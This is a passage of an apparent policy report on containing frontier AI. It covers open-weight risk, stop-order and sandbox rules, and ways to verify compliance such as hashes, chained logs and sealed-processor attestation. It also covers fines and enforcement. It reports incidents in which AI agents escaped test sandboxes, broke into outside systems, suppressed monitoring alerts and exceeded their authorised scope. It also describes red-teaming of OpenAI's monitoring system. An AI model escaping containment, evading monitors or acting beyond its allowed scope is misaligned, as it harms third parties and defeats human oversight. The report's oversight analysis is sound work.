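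OpenAI's newer idea is to set limits partly by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise per unit of text. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. But each developer cuts text into units in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 500. One developer cuts the passage into 200 units and gets a perplexity of e^(500/200), or about 12.2. The other cuts it into 250 units and gets e^(500/250), or about 7.4. The lower perplexity makes the second model look much better, even though both predict the passage equally well.

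Dividing by the number of characters would solve that problem, but others remain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The company has published how its own models' scores changed over time, but it calculated the scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

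No single measurement is good enough to assign a containment level. A workable rule would set a provisional level before training, based on the planned computing power and the previous model's results. Any credible test result could raise the level immediately, whoever ran the test. Lowering it would require the agreement of an independent tester, because a lower level saves the developer money.

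### Weights that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for containment, because a developer that publishes the weights gives up all three limits at once.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper argues that a developer that controls all access to a model can make it very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so, by combining safety training, filters and user monitoring. A developer that publishes the weights loses most of these protections, because users can remove the filters and nobody sees what they ask. He expects a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

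The case for publishing weights is also strong, and much of it is that open models are easier to test. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open model, look inside it and repeat others' experiments without needing the developer's permission or accepting its terms on publishing results. When UK AISI's access to new American models came into doubt in autumn 2026, it could still have tested any model whose weights were public. Open weights also let a hospital or a small country run a capable model on its own machines, and they stop a few companies from controlling the technology. But publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training records, so a tester who wants to know why a model behaves as it does may still need the developer's help.

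The danger that open weights add depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In summer 2026, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, another open model, also trailed the leading US models. If the four-to-seven-month gap also held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, open models with similar hacking skills would arrive between January and April 2027.

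On those figures, containing a closed model provides some months before others can use similar abilities without limits. That time is valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair software before open models can be used to find the same flaws. Because the time is limited, strict rules for closed models will do less good if nobody has a plan for when it runs out.

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and this safeguard can remain in place after the model is published. AISI tested this filtering on open protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Someone who has the missing data may be able to restore the knowledge by training the model on it.

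A rule can fully contain an open model only before publication. Testers should assume that users will remove every refusal and add whatever training they can afford. A rule could give an outside team a fixed budget to make the model as dangerous as possible, and allow publication only if the result stays below a set threshold. Most small models would probably pass easily. For a model near the threshold, the developer could first offer access through its own servers for six months. This would reveal abilities the testers had missed while the developer could still withdraw the model. Open-weight developers would object to the delay, but they cannot withdraw a model after publishing it.

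### Measures or results?

A containment rule can require operators to install a particular safeguard or to achieve a particular result. After Britain announced plans to cover loss of control in its cybersecurity bill, Richard Wainwright, a technology executive at the security company Okta, called for kill switches to be considered, Infosecurity Magazine reported. If a law only required a kill switch, a company could comply with one that took an hour to work. The law could instead require the model to stop within a minute.

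Here is a testable rule of the first kind:

> While a covered model is in training, no machine that runs it may have a network route to the public internet. Before each run and once a day during it, the operator tries to make an outside connection from every type of sandbox in use. If any attempt succeeds, the operator stops the run. The operator keeps records of these tests for two years.

And one of the second:

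A containment rule would require the operator to cut off a named research job from all model output within 60 seconds of an order from the operator's duty officer or an authorised inspector. Each year, the operator would have to demonstrate this in 299 trials without a failure, at times the inspector chooses. If the system that carries out the order were unavailable, all research jobs would have to stop.

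If the trials are independent, 299 without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the stop works at least 99 per cent of the time. At about a minute each, the trials take around five hours.

The first rule is easy to follow and to check, but it would catch only a misconfiguration like Irregular's, not unknown flaws like those in OpenAI's sandbox. Rules that require specific measures cover only the failures their drafters thought of, and they may force companies to keep outdated equipment.

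The second rule leaves the method to the operator, so it stays useful when the technology changes. It also treats companies with different systems equally. This matters to OpenAI, whose leaders want shared standards to allow for different technical approaches. They complain that the company put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. But the rule has no effect if nobody gives the order, so an operator also needs the staged escapes.

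Safety cases combine the two approaches, since the developer chooses its own measures and then has to argue that they achieve the result. OpenAI admits that these arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A rule should require a trial rather than an argument where a simple trial can settle the question, such as whether the developer can stop a model.

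To prevent theft of model weights, legislators would do better to prescribe security measures than results. 80,000 Hours suggests that Congress could make companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models, but compliance with that rule would be hard to test. Nobody can stage a realistic operation by a foreign intelligence service 299 times, and a company that has never noticed a theft can't tell whether its defences worked or the thief went undetected. The prescribed measures could include a cap on outgoing data and a short list of people with access to the weights, and legislators would need to update them as attackers improve.

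## How could compliance be checked without taking the developer's word?

A cap on the data leaving a cluster protects model weights only if the developer applies it. An inspector can ask whether it does, but a developer that would be penalized for saying no will probably say yes. Records, staff and cryptography can provide better evidence than the developer's answer.

### Records and compliance reviews

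A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review checks whether following it would keep the risk acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines compliance reviews, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, published in October and November (METR, 2026), are closer to adequacy reviews.

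Homewood and colleagues divide a reviewer's evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a safety team will approve every model before staff use it. The organisation chart shows that the team exists, and the written procedure shows how it should decide. Interviews show whether the team has time to do the job, and the deployment system shows whether any model was deployed before the team approved it.

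To check a promise of "strong security", a reviewer first has to turn it into specific controls that the company either meets or doesn't, such as limiting access to the model weights to fewer than 50 people. The cheapest option that Homewood and colleagues describe skips this step, so the reviewer and the company may disagree about what its framework promised. The most thorough option uses a comprehensive set of controls, repeats the review every 12 months, and has the company delay certain actions until it complies in key areas.

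The reviewer, not the company, should pick which records to read. If 10 out of 1,000 internal deployments skipped the safety team, a random sample of 50 would miss all 10 about 60 per cent of the time. The reviewer would need to read about 260 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10.

A review will miss anything that nobody wrote down, and a backdated document may mislead the reviewers. It also creates a security risk, because another organisation sees details of the developer's security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Escorts, reading rooms and a record of every file the reviewer opens reduce this risk, but they also show the developer what the reviewer is looking for.

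### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, but only if they feel safe doing so. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the reason, its staff may be more careful about what they tell assessors.

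California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that employers must provide an anonymous way to report. Once an employee shows that a violation is more likely than not, the company has to prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure channel and need to know their rights.

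SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover outside evaluators. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that legislators cut protections for them at the last minute. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore bar an evaluator from taking a concern to the company's board, a regulator or the public, even when mass harm is imminent. Such agreements are common. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post METR published.

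A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It was still pending in November 2026, after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track it in September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Because the bill covers contractors, it might protect an evaluator that the developer hires, but whether it would protect one that works unpaid, as METR does, is less clear. Connecticut has passed its own rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

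Whistleblowers are the best source on deliberate concealment, because at least one insider must know about it. But they can't report a fault that nobody has noticed. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test environment was offline, so nobody at either company could have reported that it was online.

### Inspectors who stay

A reviewer who visits once a year sees how a company behaves when it expects a review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). They can walk into the control room and see what staff do when no review is due.

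Inspection hours at US nuclear reactors have fallen since 2025, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started steering inspectors towards the minimum number of samples for each procedure. The NRC justifies this by saying that reactors have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so regulators have no basis yet for deciding which inspections to cut.

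The closest AI equivalent is METR's team of six at Anthropic. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's own comparison with bank supervision counts against the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag for *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, and he expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. That seems likely if they try to cover everything, but they could achieve more by following a few randomly chosen decisions from start to finish.

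Embedded evaluators also work at the developer's invitation, whereas an NRC inspector has a legal right to be there. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026 to attack its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes, so the public still has only the developer's word for that.

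A rule could address hidden redactions with little effort by requiring every outside report to include a statement about them. In its cross-company risk report earlier in the year, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

### Fingerprints and tamper-evident logs

Suppose an inspector examines a model in March, and in June the developer describes what it says is the same model. The inspector can check by comparing hashes of the two model files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches.

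A developer that registers a hash of a model's weights before testing commits itself to those weights without revealing them. The inspector can later recompute the hash on the developer's own machines, using software the inspector trusts, and compare the two. A dishonest developer could register ten versions and afterwards point to whichever did best, so the register should accept only one hash for each named version. It should also hold hashes of the model's standing instructions and tools, since these affect its behaviour. But a changed hash doesn't show whether the change is harmful, because compressing a model to save memory alters the hash as completely as swapping in a different model.

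Hashes can also protect a log. Each entry gets a link, which is the hash of the previous link, the entry's number and the entry itself:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces. If someone edits entry 40, link 40 changes, and so does every link after it. The developer could still recalculate the chain from entry 40 onwards and present the new version as the original. To prevent this, the developer has to give the latest link to an outsider at regular intervals. If it does so every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without getting caught.

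*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool with a tamper-evident log, built for the EU's regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test programmes that every member state must set up by August 2027. The log works for two of the tool's components so far. Buscemi and colleagues rate its assurance as only partial, because it also depends on accurate clocks and on who keeps the published hash. A chained log also misses any event the software fails to record.

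### Attestation by a sealed processor

Some processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it loaded there, which is called an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when the developer won't hand over the weights and the tester won't hand over the questions:

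1. The chip loads the test software into the sealed area and hashes it. The software creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
2. The chip signs the hash and the public key with a secret key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
3. The developer and the tester each check that signature with the manufacturer's public key. They also compare the hash with that of software they have already inspected.
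4. The developer encrypts the weights, and the tester encrypts the questions and scoring code, so that only the sealed area can open them.
5. The software runs the test. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the weights and the test to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model inside a TEE, each answer can come with a signed statement that the tested weights produced it.

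The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights. It produced 1.84 tokens (units of text) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but its price table suggests about 48 times, with 100,000 tokens costing $5.80 inside the TEE and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The 21.7 figure matches an ordinary processor with no TEE.

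The sealed area also had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed copy. It scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version on the graphics processor. The attestation can prove that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics processors with TEEs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they had not built such a system. A frontier model would need several of these processors combined into one sealed area, which was not yet possible in 2025.

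*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies the idea to agents. A planning model processes the user's request and lists the tool calls it should require, in order. A monitor inside the TEE compares every action with the list, blocks any that don't match and records its decisions in a hash-chained log. Because one hardware signature covers the whole log, the process added less than 1 per cent to the running time, on top of the TEE's own overhead, which earlier benchmarks had put at under 7 per cent.

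KNOX blocked every unplanned tool call in tests on three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, though the tools were simulated and returned placeholder replies. It did less well when another AI model had to judge whether sending someone's data would break privacy law. The judge caught every unlawful disclosure by two of the models but only 81.8 per cent of those by the third. A fixed list of actions also suits routine office work much better than research or hacking tests, where nobody can list the steps in advance.

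Both systems require everyone to trust the company that made the hardware. Duddu and colleagues also exclude from their analysis attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine. This is a serious limitation when checking a developer that owns its data centre, because its staff can open the racks at any time.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer proves mathematically that the weights with the registered hash produced a particular output, and the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

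Many of these proofs turn the calculation into polynomials, which the checker tests at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the checker chooses from 2¹²⁸ points, a false calculation has at most about a 3 in 10³³ chance of passing.

The obstacle is the computing needed to produce the proof. A large model does billions of multiplications for each token, and the proof has to cover all of them. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower. If it is 1,000 times slower, a one-hour test would take about six weeks.

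### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation shows that a test ran as stated, even if the test was useless. A developer could write ten easy questions, and the model's perfect score would carry a genuine signature. Even a good test can miss a model's hidden aim, which is the limit Seth and Sankarapu describe, and attesting the test doesn't remove that limit.

The signature also covers only one machine at one time. A customer who checks the statement attached to each answer knows that the tested weights produced that answer, but the developer could run a different version for customers who don't check, or for its own staff. A law could require a statement with every answer, including answers to employees. That would be far too expensive at 48 times the normal cost, but might be acceptable if the overhead fell below 10 per cent.

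Undeclared models are harder to deal with, because all these technical checks start from a model that somebody has declared. An inspector looking for a secret training run would have to start from the computing power instead. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and its records of jobs, repairs and idle time account for 190 million. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the missing 26 million hours are enough for about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That could train a model above the EU's threshold, though not above California's. Electricity bills would show whether the chips were really idle. A developer could still disguise the run as many small declared jobs, or use chips that the inspector doesn't know about. (Tracking chips is mainly a question for agreements between governments.)

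A copy of an existing model is easier to hide. Running a copy uses chips and power, but storing one takes only a disk. Sharkey and colleagues recommend tracking the weights of highly capable systems so that every copy's location is known. An inspector can check who had access to the weights and how much data left the building. Neither check would prove that no other copy exists, and inspectors would probably have the best chance of finding one through an employee who knows about it.

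### An example: "This training run had no internet access"

To check such a claim from a developer, an inspector first needs it in a precise form, with the name of the run, its start and end times, and every machine it used. The claim must also cover indirect routes. OpenAI's agents got out in July through an internal service, so "no direct connection" would not be enough.

| Evidence | What it could miss |
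|---|---|
| Network plans and firewall settings, read on site | Errors in the plan, or a setting that someone changed for an hour |
| The inspector's own attempts to connect out from each type of sandbox | Routes that depend on an unknown flaw, or that opened between attempts |
| Traffic logs from the edge of the cluster, with a hash lodged outside every hour | Exits that nobody logs, and traffic disguised as something permitted |
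| Traffic totals from the developer's internet provider | Small transfers, or a second provider |
| Attested records of attempts to use the network | Machines without a TEE |
| A search of agents' transcripts for facts published after the run began | False entries, and connections that left no trace in the text |
| The run's chip-hours, compared with the machines inspected | Machines missing from both records |
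| Private interviews with network engineers | Faults they haven't noticed, or are afraid to mention |

The attested records are the least ready of these. Duddu and colleagues write that KNOX would let an outsider confirm that the system allowed no network calls, that the operating system enforced this and that no call got through. But they concede that the hardware's signature alone can't verify that the filters were installed. They know how to fix this but leave it for future work. KNOX has also run only small agents, not a training job across thousands of chips.

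An inspector who suspects deceit should give the most weight to the connection attempts and the provider's totals, because the developer controls neither. Most of the other evidence comes from the developer's own equipment or staff.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 such runs have a route to the internet, 8 through a misconfiguration and 2 through an unknown flaw. If the checks catch 95 per cent of the misconfigurations and 30 per cent of the flaws, they will miss 1.8 of the 10 on average. A run that passes would then have about a 2 per cent chance of having had internet access, down from 10 per cent, and most of the remaining risk would come from unknown flaws. This assumes an honest developer, since one that knew about the route and wanted to hide it could prepare for most of the checks.

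The inspector could therefore sign a statement that the checks found no connection through any known exit and would probably have found a misconfiguration if there had been one. The developer's original sentence is stronger than the checks can support, so the inspector could not properly sign it.

If the inspector arrives after the run has finished, the sandboxes may no longer exist, and nobody can lodge the run's hashes retrospectively. A rule should therefore require the developer to notify the inspector before the run starts and to collect the evidence from the first hour.

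### What could be used now

Compliance reviews, random checks of records, private interviews, hashes and chained logs need no new technology. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes, so a developer would have little reason to object that registering every version it tests takes too long. The main work is to set up a register outside the company and make the developer use it.

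Protecting evaluators who report a danger requires a change in the law or a clause in their contracts that lets them go to a regulator. Resident inspection is at the pilot stage. A regulator could start with a small team at each of the largest developers, but each team would need a legal right of entry and enough staff to do more than read documents.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are ready for smaller jobs, such as proving which version of a monitoring program was running, or testing a small model whose owner won't share it. Attesting a whole frontier model or its training is still at the research stage. Zero-knowledge proofs at that scale are too, although they may become practical sooner for small components, such as a classifier that screens requests. No technical method, even in research, could show that a developer has no hidden copy of its weights.

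## What happens to a developer that breaks a norm?

Suppose an inspector finds that a training run had a route to the internet, although the developer had said it didn't. The developer has broken a containment norm and probably a transparency norm too. The consequences depend largely on where it does business.

The possible consequences, from weakest to strongest, are bad publicity, lost contracts or insurance, liability in court, fines, an order to change or withdraw a model, and refusal of a licence. The table shows which of these exist for each of the three norms in the EU and in the three American states with the most detailed laws on frontier AI.

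| Consequence | Transparency | Testability | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anywhere, once somebody notices | An evaluator can say what it was refused, if its contract allows | Anywhere, often after a victim speaks up |
| Lost contracts or insurance | Customers and insurers decide | Same | Same |
| Liability in court | Suits over misleading safety claims | Only if the developer broke a contract or a public promise | Public nuisance suits and victims' own claims |
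| Fines | EU, California, New York (from 2027), Illinois | EU, for refusing officials access; Illinois, for a missing audit | EU; in the states, mainly for breaking the developer's own framework |
| Order to change or withdraw a model | EU | EU | EU; possibly a state court |
| Refusal of a licence | None, though New York and Illinois require a filing from 2027 | None | None |

Publicity costs a regulator nothing, but it can penalise developers for disclosing problems. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they improve. California's attorney general has cited both against the company, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He would have had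 less evidence against a developer that had published neither. Lower penalties for breaches that a developer promptly reports itself would offset some of this disincentive.

Customers can insist on seeing an audit before signing a contract, and an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't allow one. But insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has produced few so far. Insurers also struggle when one cause leads to many claims at once, as a fault in a widely used model could.

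### What the fines would cost

The EU's fines are the largest. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives officials misleading information, denies them access to a model they want to evaluate, or fails to take corrective measures they have requested.

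The American laws punish fewer failings, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about its risks or its compliance, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) sets the same amounts as New York and also penalizes failure to have an audit.

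For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fines would be:

| Law | First violation | Later violations | Time the company takes to earn the first fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | 26 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | 26 minutes |

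Ten violations would cost a developer at most $10 million in California and $28 million in each of the other two states. But SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a developer's framework promises to restrict access to its model weights and the developer leaves them open to all staff for 90 days, a court might count one violation or 90.

Suppose skipping a safeguard would let the company release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the state were certain to find out. A $600 million fine would, if the company thought its chance of paying it was above about 1 in 12. The chance of paying the maximum may well be lower than that, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The provider can also respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce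 or increase the fine.

Legislators in California and New York started with higher fines. A California Legislature analysis records that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a cut in New York from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest" and said the governor had pressed for lower penalties. On the invented figures above, even $30 million would have been too little. The American fines are weak mainly because they are flat amounts, which matter less each year as the companies grow.

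A small fine can still do some good. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, and if a court rules that the company lied about safety, lost customers and investors' claims might cost it more than the fine.

### Withdrawal and licences

The EU can also act against the model itself. Under the AI Act, officials may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding. To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article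 92* page.

The penalty clauses of the three American laws impose only financial penalties. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois will require from January 2027 come closest to a licence, but they cover ownership and contacts, not safety. In Illinois, the specific penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A full year of those daily penalties would total $365,000, which a company with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in about every ten minutes.

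### What regulators had done by December 2026

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which happened in Europe.

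The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that by mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. In November, Virkkunen said a formal investigation could still follow.

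The Act may not apply to the worst incidents, because they happened during testing and it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have contested the Act's reach for this reason. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover agents that got out of a sandbox and failed to break into anything, although the weakness in the sandbox would be the same.

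In the United States, California has gone furthest. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the end of September and sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law also covers business conduct that breaks other laws. But it would have been an awkward basis for the whole case, because most of its reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophe, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

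The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test, in a flawed environment, models that it knew were dangerous. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replied that the case appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers' agents also broke into outside systems, but OpenAI had several warnings before the July attack, so its case differs from a misconfiguration that nobody had noticed.

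Public nuisance law is useful for containment because a court can order a company to stop creating a risk before it injures anyone. But the law is vague. A developer can check whether it published a framework, but it can't know in advance how secure a sandbox must be for a judge to accept it. If California wins, a judge rather than a legislature may write the first detailed containment rule that binds a frontier developer.

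Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach earlier that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Congress can use an inquiry to compel testimony and embarrass a company, but not to fine it.

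### What companies did without being forced

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which sets out four steps on internal controls, outside auditing and board oversight. NPR interpreted it as a signal that no federal regulation was coming for now.

The Cato Institute suggests that the FTC can punish a signatory for dropping one of the steps. Even so, a company could hire an undemanding auditor, ignore the findings, and still have done roughly what it promised. The accord would be easier to enforce if each company published the auditor's mandate and said what it would do after a bad report.

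A company can also withdraw a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone, with rivals close behind, loses influence while the dangerous work continues elsewhere. This is reasonable for one company, but if two closely matched companies both follow the new policy, neither will pause, even if each would gladly do so provided the other did too.

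OpenAI paused training more than once. In August it suspended some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in training got past its network restrictions, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Soon afterwards it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

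These decisions show that a developer can restrain itself despite competition. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned release although no regulator had ordered it to. But each decision followed an incident or a bad test result, and OpenAI alone decided when the danger had passed. It also kept selling GPT-6 Astra while it shelved the model's successor. Customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so in that case the safe choice also served OpenAI's commercial interest. A model that obeys its users perfectly but could help one of them build a weapon would be a harder test of self-restraint, because most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers.

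If courts punish broken promises, companies also have a reason to promise less. SB 53 makes a developer liable for breaking its own framework, and California's suit treats OpenAI's safety assurances as deceptive. A careful lawyer would therefore change "will" to "may" throughout the framework. Setting minimum duties in law would prevent this, because a developer couldn't escape a duty by leaving it out of its framework.

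### What makes enforcement hard

#### Staff and information

California developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, whose usual work includes responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The office needs staff who can understand a report on a model that deceived its monitors, and those people could earn far more at the company that submitted the report. Illinois and New York make large developers pay the cost of administering their laws, which protects the staff from budget cuts, but staff can still leave for better-paid jobs.

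Even an expert regulator sees mostly what developers choose to record, and the power to demand documents helps only if officials know which ones to ask for. More than a year after the Act's reporting duties began to apply, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from newspapers. Bonta likewise says that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent.

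The federal government has tried to build its own expertise. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't depend on developers for money. This would help, but the scheme is voluntary, so a developer that disliked the assessor could leave.

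#### State against federal authority

Congress can override state AI laws, and companies that operate nationally would rather follow one set of rules than several. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By autumn 2026, California Attorney General Bonta said he had opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

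SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The contract exception gets less attention but could matter more, because it doesn't require a vote in Congress. A federal agency buying a model for secret work could write terms that strictly conflict with some of the state's disclosure duties.

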